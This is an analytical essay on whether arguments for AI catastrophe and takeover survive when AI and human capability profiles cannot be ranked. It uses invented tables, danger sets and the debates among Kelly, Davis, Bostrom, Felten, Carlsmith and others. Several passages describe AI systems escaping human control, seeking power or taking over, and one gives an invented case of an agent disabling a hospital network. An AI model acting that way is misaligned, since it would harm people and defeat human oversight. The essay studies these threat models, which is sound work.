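# AI risk arguments that survive incomparability between AI systems and humans

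## Comparing AI systems and humans when neither is better at everything

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, or take control of the world away from people, often start from the claim that AI systems will become more intelligent than humans and that the more intelligent party will get its way. This claim assumes that intelligence can be ranked on a scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes the usual scale, which runs from "narrow" AI, good at a small range of tasks, through artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly on a par with people, to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the scale because they expect AI to go on combining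 superhuman skill at some things with subhuman performance at others, sometimes within a single field.

In measurements so far, neither AI systems nor humans are better at everything. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific assessment, leading AI systems in 2025 reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for a group of AI systems. The systems have similar profiles, with strong results on language, factual memory and social cognition, and weak results on planning actions and keeping track of objects that are out of sight.

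If no scale ranks AI systems and humans overall, some arguments about AI catastrophe may no longer work. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* that the risks researchers emphasize tend to follow from their view of what intelligence is. "Realists", who hold that intelligence is one capacity measurable in any system, treat superintelligence as the main danger. "Pluralists", who hold that it is a collection of capacities with no common measure, give more weight to separate and nearer harms such as misinformation or bias in criminal justice. Neither view logically requires these priorities. A pluralist can deny that any scale puts an AI system above humanity and still ask whether the system's particular mix of abilities would be enough for a disaster.

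An argument can establish a risk of catastrophe without establishing a risk of takeover. A catastrophe is harm on a vast scale, and it may leave humans in control. For example, a terrorist group could use an AI system to design a pathogen that kills millions of people. In a takeover, AI systems gain control that humanity cannot win back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes takeover as a loss of control to the AI systems themselves, which may prefer a world where they are fully in control if their goals do not match human interests.

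### Profiles, dominance and single scores

A capability profile is a list of how well a system, person or group does on each of several abilities. One profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Two profiles are incomparable if each is better than the other on some ability, so neither dominates. These notions come from multi-objective optimization, the branch of mathematics that deals with choices between competing goals. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) defines dominance, also called Pareto dominance, in this way, and *Many Objective Problems Where Crossover is Provably Essential* (2024) has a compact definition of incomparability.

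The following numbers are invented. They give humans and an AI system a level from 0 to 10 on six abilities.

| Ability | Humans | AI system | AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| Biology | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Persuasion | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| AI research | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Long-term planning | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Physical action | 9 | 2 | −7 |

The AI system leads on four abilities and humans lead on two, so their profiles are incomparable. Ranking them requires scalarization, which uses a rule to turn each profile into a single number. The most common rule is a weighted average. Humans score higher with equal weights, 6.83 to 6.33, but the AI system scores higher, 7.1 to 6.5, with weights of 3, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1 in the order of the table.

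The order is easy to reverse. Raising the weight on hacking above 2 while the others stay at 1 is enough. So is dropping physical action from the list, since the equal-weight averages of the remaining five abilities are 7.2 for the AI system and 6.4 for humans. Any two incomparable profiles can be ranked either way with some choice of positive weights, because enough weight can always be put on an ability where the preferred side leads. If one profile dominates the other, however, every weighted average with positive weights ranks it first. Averaging also assumes that a point of hacking and a point of physical action are the same size, whereas dominance requires only an order within each ability.

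When a scoring scheme combines several abilities into one total, the total depends on the chosen weights and can hide a serious weakness. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) split human cognition into ten abilities and gave each a weight of 10%. Measured against a well-educated adult, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, though both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. They concede that their weights are one of many possible choices and that the total could mislead, since a system that scored 90% but couldn't store long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system that scored 90% on processing speed would gain nine points toward general intelligence even if it retained nothing from one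 session to the next.

A nonlinear formula could lower a system's whole score for serious incompetence at an important type of task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider such a formula and think it no less arbitrary than simpler ones. If Model X puts a system's intelligence at 3.56, an about equally plausible Model Y will give a very different figure.

Single scores can still be useful despite their objection. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits one capability score to each AI model, and these scores predict the models' benchmark results well, even though, as the paper acknowledges, one model may be better than another at coding and worse at understanding images. But developers build AI models in similar ways, and a score that ranks these models gives no guidance on where to place humans among them.

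It is also unclear which humans AI systems should be compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Google DeepMind's Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), proposes testing AI systems and a representative sample of adults on ten cognitive faculties and recording the percentage of the sample that each system outperforms on each faculty. The paper describes three hypothetical systems. The first falls below the human median on some faculties. The second beats the median on all ten and so dominates the median profile, though any given person may still outperform it on some faculty. The third beats the best score in the sample on every faculty and so dominates each person in it. Even this would not show that the system dominates all humans, because, as the paper notes, a practical sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. Percentiles are also limited for assessing risk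 because they don't show how far a system exceeds the best person in the sample. A system that is slightly better than that person and one that is a thousand times better both outperform 100% of the sample.

### Why dominance becomes rare

Dominance gets harder to achieve as the list of abilities grows, since a single exception destroys it. Allmendinger and colleagues give a simple calculation. Take two profiles over n abilities, ignore ties, and let a fair coin decide for each ability which profile is better. The chance that the first profile wins every toss is (1/2)^n. The second has the same chance, so the probability that one of them dominates is 2 × (1/2)^n, or 2^(1−n). The probability that they are incomparable is therefore

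1 − 2^(1−n).

If an AI system and a human were equally likely to be better at each ability, independently of the others, the chance that neither would be better at everything is 50% for two abilities, 75% for three, about 97% for six, and 99.8% for the ten faculties of the DeepMind framework. Allmendinger's team found a similar pattern in experiments on randomly generated optimization problems. With two objectives, fewer than 5% of the possible solutions were not dominated by any other solution. That share rose to about half with seven objectives and more than 99% with twenty.

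The calculation assumes that the tosses are independent and the coins fair, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI. If a system that is good at one thing is usually good at others, dominance becomes more likely. Progress may also raise an AI system's chance of winning each comparison above one half. Yet even a system with a 90% chance of beating humans on each of six abilities, independently, would beat them on all six only 53% of the time. The coin-toss model doesn't forecast what AI systems will look like, but it does explain why an argument that requires AI to be superior at everything may not apply for a long time, and why the date when it first applies depends on how finely the list of abilities is divided.

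### The danger set

An AI system can be dangerous without being better than humans overall, just as a burglar only has to be good enough at opening a particular door. The danger set for a given harm is the set of capability profiles that would be enough to cause it, given the defences at the time. This set changes with the harm and the defences.

Continuing the invented example, suppose that shutting down a country's power grid for a month takes hacking of at least 8 and long-term planning of at least 4. The AI system scores 9 and 5, so it is in the danger set for that harm. Suppose also that a takeover requires hacking and persuasion of at least 8, planning of at least 7 and physical action of at least 5. The same system is outside that set because its planning and physical action are too low. Suppose a second AI system is one point better than humans at everything, with scores of 7, 7,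 7, 7, 9 and 10. It dominates humans but cannot shut down the grid, because its hacking is only 7.

So a profile can be dangerous in the stated way without ranking above humans, and the reverse is also possible. An argument for AI risk has to show that some profile developers are likely to build lies in the danger set, which calls for different evidence than showing that the profile ranks above the human one. The literature on risk already separates the two claims in places. Hendrycks and colleagues define a "Pandemic AI", able to engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen, and a "Cyberwarfare AI", able to run sophisticated campaigns against critical infrastructure, and note that such strategically relevant types of AI can arrive before or after AGI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that not every harmful outcome requires broad excellence. A narrow ability can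 be enough if it works through a powerful interface, and several moderate abilities may be enough in combination.

"Suffice" covers only capacity. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, which they call its propensities. A system in the danger set may have no propensity to cause the harm and no user who wants it to, and it may lack the necessary tools or permissions. Membership in the set is only one part of an argument about risk, but it is the part that the lack of a ranking seems to threaten.

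Engineers can express conditions of this kind as fault trees, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces to the nuclear industry. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works back, through AND gates and OR gates, to the combinations of smaller events that would produce it. "Hacking of at least 8 and planning of at least 4" is an AND gate. If bribing an operator would also bring down the grid, an OR gate adds persuasion as a second route, and the danger set grows.

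Writers on AI risk usually assume that more ability never removes the danger. Formally, they treat the danger set as upward closed, meaning that if it contains a profile, it also contains every profile that dominates that one. Any danger set defined by combining minimum levels with AND and OR has this property, because raising a level cannot break a condition such as "at least 8". The assumption is intuitive because a more able system can do whatever a less able one can and need not use its extra abilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) relies on a similar assumption when it ties loss of control to sufficient capability in key areas, such as cyberattack and deception, and adds that the damage also grows with capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the weaker claim that risks "generally" increase with autonomy,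 generality and intelligence. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers AI systems that pursue objectives defined by outcomes. It attributes the risk to extraordinary competence and concludes from a mathematical model that limiting capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe.

A better-behaved AI system can still pose more risk. Anthropic described its model Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned to date, meaning its behaviour best matched its developers' intentions, but also as the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to a careful, seasoned mountaineering guide who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains that more capable models can do more harm if they fail.

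Upward closure can fail when the harm is an accident. In a 2017 post on the Cambridge Blog, Hernández-Orallo argued that the immediate danger from autonomous systems is their "infraintelligence". A system needs intelligence to foresee the consequences of its actions, understand what the law allows and cope with the unexpected, so he proposed worrying about "supersilly robots" before supersmart ones. For example, an AI agent with hacking at 9 and planning at 2 might disable a hospital's network while searching for a file. With planning at 8, it might foresee the result and stop, if it had any reason to avoid the harm. Jackson and colleagues likewise describe a risk-assessment framework in which competence and incompetence each produce their own hazards. Upward closure is a reasonable assumption for takeover, where a system must win control and hold it against resistance, but for large accidents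 one has to argue for it case by case.

Human defences change which capability profiles fall in the danger set, even if the profiles stay the same. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that society's infrastructure adapts as AI improves, so the level of capability that counts as dangerous is likely to change and needs regular reassessment. For example, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview so that defenders could find and patch flaws in their own code before such a model became widely available. In a month of tests, the model had found "thousands" of high-severity vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, which also notes that 99% of them had not yet been fixed and that Anthropic had not reported how many it had validated. If patching raised the hacking level needed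 for the hypothetical grid attack from 8 to 10, the AI system with a 9 would leave the danger set without losing any ability. The required level can also fall, for instance when a utility connects more of its controls to the internet.

A risk argument that does not rank AI systems and humans overall avoids one measurement problem, but it still depends on locating the boundary, which is hard. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail. This is harder for AI systems because they are general-purpose and work in open-ended settings. Jackson and colleagues report that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios.

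Risk analysts want a probability of harm, which is a single number that puts every profile in order, so a critic might object that it reintroduces a single scale. Formally that is correct, and a probability is more useful than a sharp boundary when nobody knows exactly where the boundary runs. But it ranks threats against given defences rather than ranking minds. The order also depends on the harm. In the invented example, the AI system is the greater threat to the power grid, but humans are the greater threat if the harm requires storming a building. If the grid's operators patch their software overnight, the AI system's probability of causing harm falls even though its capabilities have not changed.

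## The case that takeover arguments fail without a ranking

Some sceptics argue that if intelligence has no scale, the forecast that machines will become smarter than people and then take control has no content. The technology writer Kevin Kelly gave a popular version of this argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), where he called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He compared ranking intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, which put fish below mammals and mammals below people. Every living species has come through the same three billion years of reproduction, so a cockroach is as evolved as a human. Kelly thinks intelligence has no ladder either. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and squirrels remember where they put several thousand acorns, which people can't do.

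Kelly also predicts that AI systems will exceed people in many ways but that no single system will do everything better. He argues that engineers can't optimize every dimension at once, so a general-purpose mind will do many things passably but none as well as a specialized one. He takes physical machines as a precedent. After two hundred years of industry, machines can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average human at every physical task.

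The trade-off is real for a designer with fixed resources, but it doesn't stop AI from surpassing humans. Human minds face trade-offs too, and Kelly describes them as a very specific type that evolved for survival on this planet. An AI system with far more computing power than a brain could lose to specialized software at every task and still beat people at all of them. The precedent of physical machines is better evidence, though it may partly reflect a lack of demand. Nobody needs one machine that lifts containers and cuts hair, whereas AI developers do want one system for most cognitive work. Kelly also asks why humans couldn't already be at the limit of intelligence. But he grants that calculators beat people at arithmetic and search engines beat them at memory, so humans aren't at the limit for those abilities.

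Kelly concludes that a takeover is highly unlikely but possible. He compares it to an asteroid strike, which justifies some preparation but shouldn't govern policy on everything else. His low estimate depends on his other claims, about trade-offs, limits, and intelligence being only one factor in progress, and doesn't follow from the lack of a ranking.

### Davis on Bostrom

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as a one-dimensional quantity and writes differential equations for its growth. Davis expects Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thinks the argument depends on it. Without it, he argues, there is much less reason to expect machines to pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. Processing speed and memory size are one-dimensional,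 but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. Davis adds that running faster only saves time, since a machine one-tenth as fast can do all the same things if given ten times as long.

Davis's other objection would apply even if intelligence could be measured on a scale. Bostrom expects a large gain in intelligence to bring a large gain in power, as it did for humans. Davis replies that the much larger growth in brain size that came before humans brought no such power. He suggests that a superintelligent machine might be to people what an elephant is to mice, which it doesn't rule despite having a far bigger brain.

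In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published a reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It points out that Bostrom offered the equations only as an illustration, and that he wrote that one could instead represent a system's abilities as a surface in a many-dimensional space. MIRI also thinks Davis underrates speed. A community of AI scientists that thought a million times faster than people, and had no other advantage, could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. The comparison with elephants and mice is a poor guide to a gap of that size, although MIRI concedes that thinking speed would matter less if a discovery required first building a particle accelerator.

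MIRI is right that a large enough lead in one ability could matter even without a single scale of intelligence. But Davis's criticism holds to the extent that, without that scale, Bostrom's argument needs evidence that a machine improving in one ability would improve in others too. A machine that keeps getting better at programming might not get better at persuasion or strategy, whereas on a single scale a machine that improves its own intelligence improves at everything. MIRI lists this among the questions that Bostrom's thesis has to answer, asking whether other abilities would keep up or "lag far behind".

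Davis still called a general AI potentially dangerous and proposed that only conventional, well-understood programs should control power grids and nuclear weapons. He also had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence.

### Pluralists and strange intelligence

Incomparability, as defined earlier, still assumes that an AI system and a human can be compared on each ability. Intelligence pluralists reject this assumption as well as the scale. Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the pluralist view with desert ants, which find their way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This method would fail in a forest, where landmarks and obstacles matter. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem, path planning, in different ways. A pluralist replies that "path planning" is a label that human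 observers attach to two different activities, each of which makes sense only for a particular creature in its own surroundings.

If the pluralists are right, dominance is as meaningless as a weighted average, because there is no shared list of abilities on which to compare anyone. But Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if every strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent explains nothing. They suggest that other properties would then be more useful, including how dangerous a system is to other agents. Membership in a danger set is such a property, since it relates a system to a harm and to the defences of the time. An engineer doesn't need to decide whether a system "hacks" in the same sense as a person to establish that it can shut down a power grid. Pluralism does make this harder to establish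 in advance, because if tests designed for people measure something else in machines, a machine's score may be a poor guide to what it can do to a grid.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel take a more moderate position. They think any single score is arbitrary, and not only because of the choice of weights. The human standard moves, since people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it. It also favours what humans are good at. A standard based on dolphin abilities would be just as fair, and people would score poorly on it for echolocation. IQ tests can't supply the scale either. A good score may go with a broader set of abilities in people, but that is a fact about humans. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, and nobody concludes from this that they match humans in general.

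They think some comparisons are not arbitrary. For example, they accept that a chess program has narrower abilities than a person "by almost any plausible metric".

They also do not infer that AI is safe. They endorse the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard. They object to dismissing a system because of one absurd mistake. An image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but optical illusions expose blind spots in people too. A single blunder doesn't justify a general conclusion about a system's abilities, for the same reason that an IQ score doesn't.

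### Mathematical attempts at a ranking

The sceptics' premise would be false if someone found a score that wasn't arbitrary. The best-known candidate is in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Always guessing one head is best with fair coins, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change strategy.

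Legg and Hutter consider every environment whose behaviour a computer can calculate, and require that the total reward in each never exceeds 1. An agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of its expected rewards:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all environments μ, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and w(μ) is the weight on that environment. This is scalarization with infinitely many abilities. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would add up to infinity.

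Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter therefore give simpler environments more weight. An environment μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

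Someone who accepts Occam's razor must still choose what Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs. A program's length depends on this machine, much as a text's length depends on its language. As an invented example, suppose agent A earns 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in another, while agent B earns 0.4 and 0.5. The example shows what the two environments contribute to each agent's score on two reference machines.

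| Reference machine | Program for environment 1 | Program for environment 2 | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 5 bits | 0.228 | 0.116 |
| Second | 5 bits | 2 bits | 0.053 | 0.138 |

A is ahead on the first machine and B on the second, though neither agent has changed.

The choice of machine hardly matters for some purposes, such as predicting a sequence. Switching machines changes program lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits, which adds only a limited number of prediction errors. The choice can matter much more for intelligence scores, because a difference of 100 bits in a program's length changes the weight of the corresponding environment by a factor of 2^100.

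Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much the scores can change. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined to get the highest possible score on a given machine. One of their constructions starts with any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as always doing nothing. It adds an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment almost all the weight. On that machine, a reward-maximising agent will obey the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, because it expects that breaking the rule would almost certainly end its rewards.

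Another construction, for an agent with a limited lifetime, uses a machine that scrambles the agent's actions in every possible way before they take effect. The agent's choices make no difference when averaged over all the scramblings, so every policy gets the same score. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective". They conclude from results of this kind that a suitable change of machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or bring the score of any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum.

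They also proved that no policy dominates another across all computable environments. For any two policies that behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second at the point where their behavior differs. As noted earlier, longer lists of abilities make dominance rarer, and an infinite list that includes every perverse environment rules it out.

An obvious remedy is to require a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the scrambling machine is unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) offers one possible criterion, that a short program on some standard machine can imitate the chosen reference machine, but someone then has to choose the standard machine.

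These results support the sceptics against anyone who claims to have a universal measure of intelligence. They matter much less for takeover arguments, because excelling in environments that reward only doing nothing does not help an AI system take over the actual world. If systems are compared only in environments that resemble the world of power grids, laboratories and governments, one system can again dominate another. A sceptic could correctly reply that restricting the environments is also a choice. But someone who asks about a particular harm has already made most of that choice, because the harm and the defences against it determine which environments matter.

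### Letting environments vote

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, tries to rank agents without giving them numerical scores. He treats environments as voters. Each environment votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it, and the problem is how to count the votes. Simple majorities can go round in a circle. Suppose three environments rank three agents as follows:

| Environment | Best | Middle | Worst |
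|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Agent A beats B in environments 1 and 3, B beats C in environments 1 and 2, and C beats A in environments 2 and 3. Each agent loses to another in two of the three environments, so there is no ranking.

To prevent circles, Alexander adds a condition about which groups of environments can decide an election. If two groups can each decide it, the environments in both groups must also be able to decide it alone. Alexander and Pedersen (2021) explain in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* that if one deciding group puts A above B and another puts B above C, the environments in both groups put A above C, and the result should too. In the example, suppose that environments 1 and 3 form a deciding group and so do environments 1 and 2. Only environment 1 is in both, so it settles every election alone. This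 is a form of Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting. With finitely many voters, any method that respects unanimous preferences, and compares two candidates only by how voters rank those two, makes one voter a dictator.

With infinitely many environments, it is mathematically possible to rank incomparable agents completely without a dictator, meaning a single environment that decides every comparison. The ranking uses an ultrafilter, a suitable collection of the groups of environments that decide comparisons, and some ultrafilters have no dictator. Once someone fixes an ultrafilter, either one of any two agents ranks higher or they tie, and the ranking has no cycles. So "smarter than" need not be meaningless.

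However, nobody can produce an explicit example of an ultrafilter without a dictator, since the proofs show only that one exists. The choice of ultrafilter is also just as open as the choice of reference machine. If A beats B in infinitely many environments and B beats A in infinitely many others, some dictator-free ultrafilters rank A above B and others rank B above A. But none of them can rank a dominated agent above the agent that dominates it.

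The method also discards information that matters for risk. An agent gets the same vote in an environment whether it earns 10,000 more than its rival or 0.00001 more, so a slight lead in hacking counts as much as an overwhelming one. Alexander also proves that a team that acts as A in some situations and as B in others always ties with A or with B, even if it combines the strengths of both. He warns that his definition isn't really appropriate for human intelligence, because its agents never change from one environment to the next. Alexander and Pedersen note that rankings may not carry over between versions of the model with and without chance.

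### Good and Bostrom without a scale

Classic arguments for an intelligence explosion differ in how much they depend on ranking. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote. Under this definition, the machine must surpass every person at every intellectual activity, so Good doesn't need a single scale of intelligence or weights for different abilities.

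Good's next premise is that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. It follows that the ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than any person can. Good infers that it could design even better machines and that an intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. "Better" is ambiguous, but the argument works if it means better at designing machines. The other abilities can stay as they are, because by definition the first machine already surpasses people in all of them. Good still has to assume that the improvements continue and that later machines keep the first one's abilities.

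Good's reasoning therefore still holds without a ranking, but its starting point is hard to reach. A machine that surpassed everyone at every activity except judging character would not meet his definition. The definition also compares the machine only with individuals, and a machine could surpass every individual engineer while designing worse machines than a company of ten thousand. However, the definition requires more than the argument needs, since the intelligence explosion depends only on superiority in designing machines. The philosopher David Chalmers's version starts from programming ability instead.

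Bostrom's account of the path to superintelligence needs a ranking of AI systems against humans. In the passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, AI starts far below a human baseline, roughly matches it, later equals the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and finally vastly exceeds it. They compare this to climbing a mountain. A hiker who reaches the summit must pass the three-quarter mark on the way, but only if the mountain has a well-defined summit and three-quarter mark.

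An AI system can go from worse than humans at everything to better at everything without ever being equal to them. Suppose humans score 6 on each of two abilities, while AI systems progress from scores of 3 and 2, to 9 and 2, to 9 and 8. The first system is worse than humans at both abilities and the third is better at both, but the second is incomparable with them because it is better at one and worse at the other. An equal-weight average gives the second system 5.5, which places it below humans, but giving the first ability three times as much weight raises its average to 7.25, which places it above them. The date of "human-level AI" therefore depends on the weights, and so does any estimate of how long AI will take to get from there to superintelligence. Equality with humanity's combined capability is even less clear, since it also requires a rule for combining the abilities of different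 people.

Bostrom's warning can hold without these milestones. Researchers can ask when AI systems will be able to automate AI research, or defeat the defences of a particular network, without determining when AI will match humans overall. But these abilities may arrive years apart and in either order, so their dates don't give a single speed at which AI passes humanity.

Popular arguments often move from "AI is ahead on these tests" to "AI is ahead overall". This step needs either a scale of overall ability or evidence that the tested abilities go together with the rest. Bostrom avoided this step. As MIRI notes, he imagined a future AI with an IQ of 6,455 and wrote that we would have no idea what it could do, since it might only be a bundle of special-purpose programs for solving test questions.

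### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) sets out their formalization of that case. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

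Müller and Cannon think that the premise about control concerns general intelligence, a full range of abilities at or above the human level, while the premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, skill at achieving whatever goals one has. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow. A system that exceeds people in virtually all domains must also exceed them in ethical reasoning. They suggest that such a system could see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and would change its goal.

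Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A system that is very good at achieving its goals can escape control, because escape would help it achieve them. It could think about ethics and still keep its goal. Suppose a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. It has to compare the two goals by some standard, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally produce fewer, so it doesn't switch. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that offers a huge number of paperclips in return for a change of goal. He also leaves some questions open in case there are objective moral truths.

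His reply makes sense of "more intelligent" without a scale. In a footnote, he calls intelligence multidimensional and defines an increase as what amounts to dominance. But the second premise, which refers to "any level of intelligence", presupposes levels. Without a ranking, the premise would have to be that almost any goal is compatible with any capability profile that includes skill at pursuing goals.

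Giving up the ranking also weakens Müller and Cannon's objection. They derive the machine's ethical ability from a definition of superintelligence that covers virtually all domains. An AI system with superhuman hacking, persuasion and planning but poor ethical reasoning doesn't meet that definition, so they have given no reason to expect it to correct its goals. Proponents of the risk argument must then show that these abilities are enough to escape human control, because they can no longer assume this by calling the system "superintelligent". If Müller and Cannon are right that good ethical reasoning changes a system's goals, adding it would change what the system tends to do while leaving it capable of the same harm.

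### Felten's reply to Kelly

The computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He pointed out that superintelligence could still exist even if all five beliefs Kelly calls myths were false and all five of his alternatives were true. A superintelligent machine only has to outperform people, so it doesn't have to be humanlike or unlimited. Felten left open whether machine intelligence has one dimension or many, but he denied that having many would make "smarter than humans" meaningless.

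Felten gives the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major league centre fielder is vastly better at it than Felten because they are all far better at every one of those skills. A player who is better at every skill is better overall, however much throwing matters compared with hitting.

The baseball example refutes the claim that comparison is meaningless without a single scale. It does not show that AI will come to dominate people, and Kelly denies that it will, predicting that no one entity will do everything better. A reader commented under Felten's post that people know the component skills of a centre fielder but do not have a similar understanding of the components of intelligence. If a list of abilities is incomplete, an AI that dominates people on it may no longer do so when another ability is added.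 It is also much easier for a professional to dominate an amateur than to dominate another professional, who may run more slowly but hit harder.

Felten expected machines to overtake people in one dimension after another rather than at a single moment. He thought the mixed state, in which each side is better at something, had already lasted for years and might last "for quite a while". During that time no machine meets Good's definition, so anyone arguing that takeover could happen before dominance has to identify which of the machine's advantages would be enough.

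## The reply that being better at what gives power is enough

If AI systems could take over while still worse than people at some things, some of their advantages must matter more than others. One proposal is that an AI system only has to be ahead of people at the abilities that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion. This replaces dominance with restricted dominance, or dominance on a chosen list of abilities, whatever the scores on the rest.

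The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a simple version of this reply in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He says that many features decide which house is better to live in, but a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. He uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and invites anyone who objects to the word to substitute the list.

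The houses are easy to compare because Carlsmith specifies a purpose, "to live in", which makes space, warmth and plumbing relevant. The shack may be quicker to clean, but that rarely decides where people want to live. The mansion could be worse on one or two relevant features and still come first under every weighting a house hunter would seriously consider. "More intelligent" doesn't specify a purpose, so someone has to supply one. For arguments about takeover, the obvious purpose is gaining power.

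*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel and colleagues, 2017) parodies the sceptics by pretending to prove, in seven ways, that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One mock proof is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless. It could refer to height, weight or volume, people vary in all of these, and any machine will be larger on some measures and smaller on others. A 2025 blog post, *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, uses the parody to dismiss the same objection about intelligence as a quibble.

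The parody works for a container ship, which exceeds a person in height, weight and volume. It works less well for a lamp post, which is taller than a person but thinner. Whether the lamp post is larger has no clear answer until someone gives a reason for asking. A person worried about it falling over can ask about its weight and ignore its width. Like Felten's baseball example, the parody doesn't settle whether AI will be like the ship or the lamp post.

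### Humans and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No" in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and cite Davis as an example of the critics they have in mind. They accept that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power and that abilities can run into bottlenecks. But animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans still far outclass chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI could outclass humans in the same way, since nothing requires its limits to fall near the human level.

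The blog post concedes that an adult human isn't smarter than a chimpanzee in every way. But the exceptions stop mattering at some point, because humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, while chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. In the terms used here, humans have restricted dominance over chimpanzees, whose remaining advantages don't help them control what happens to their forests.

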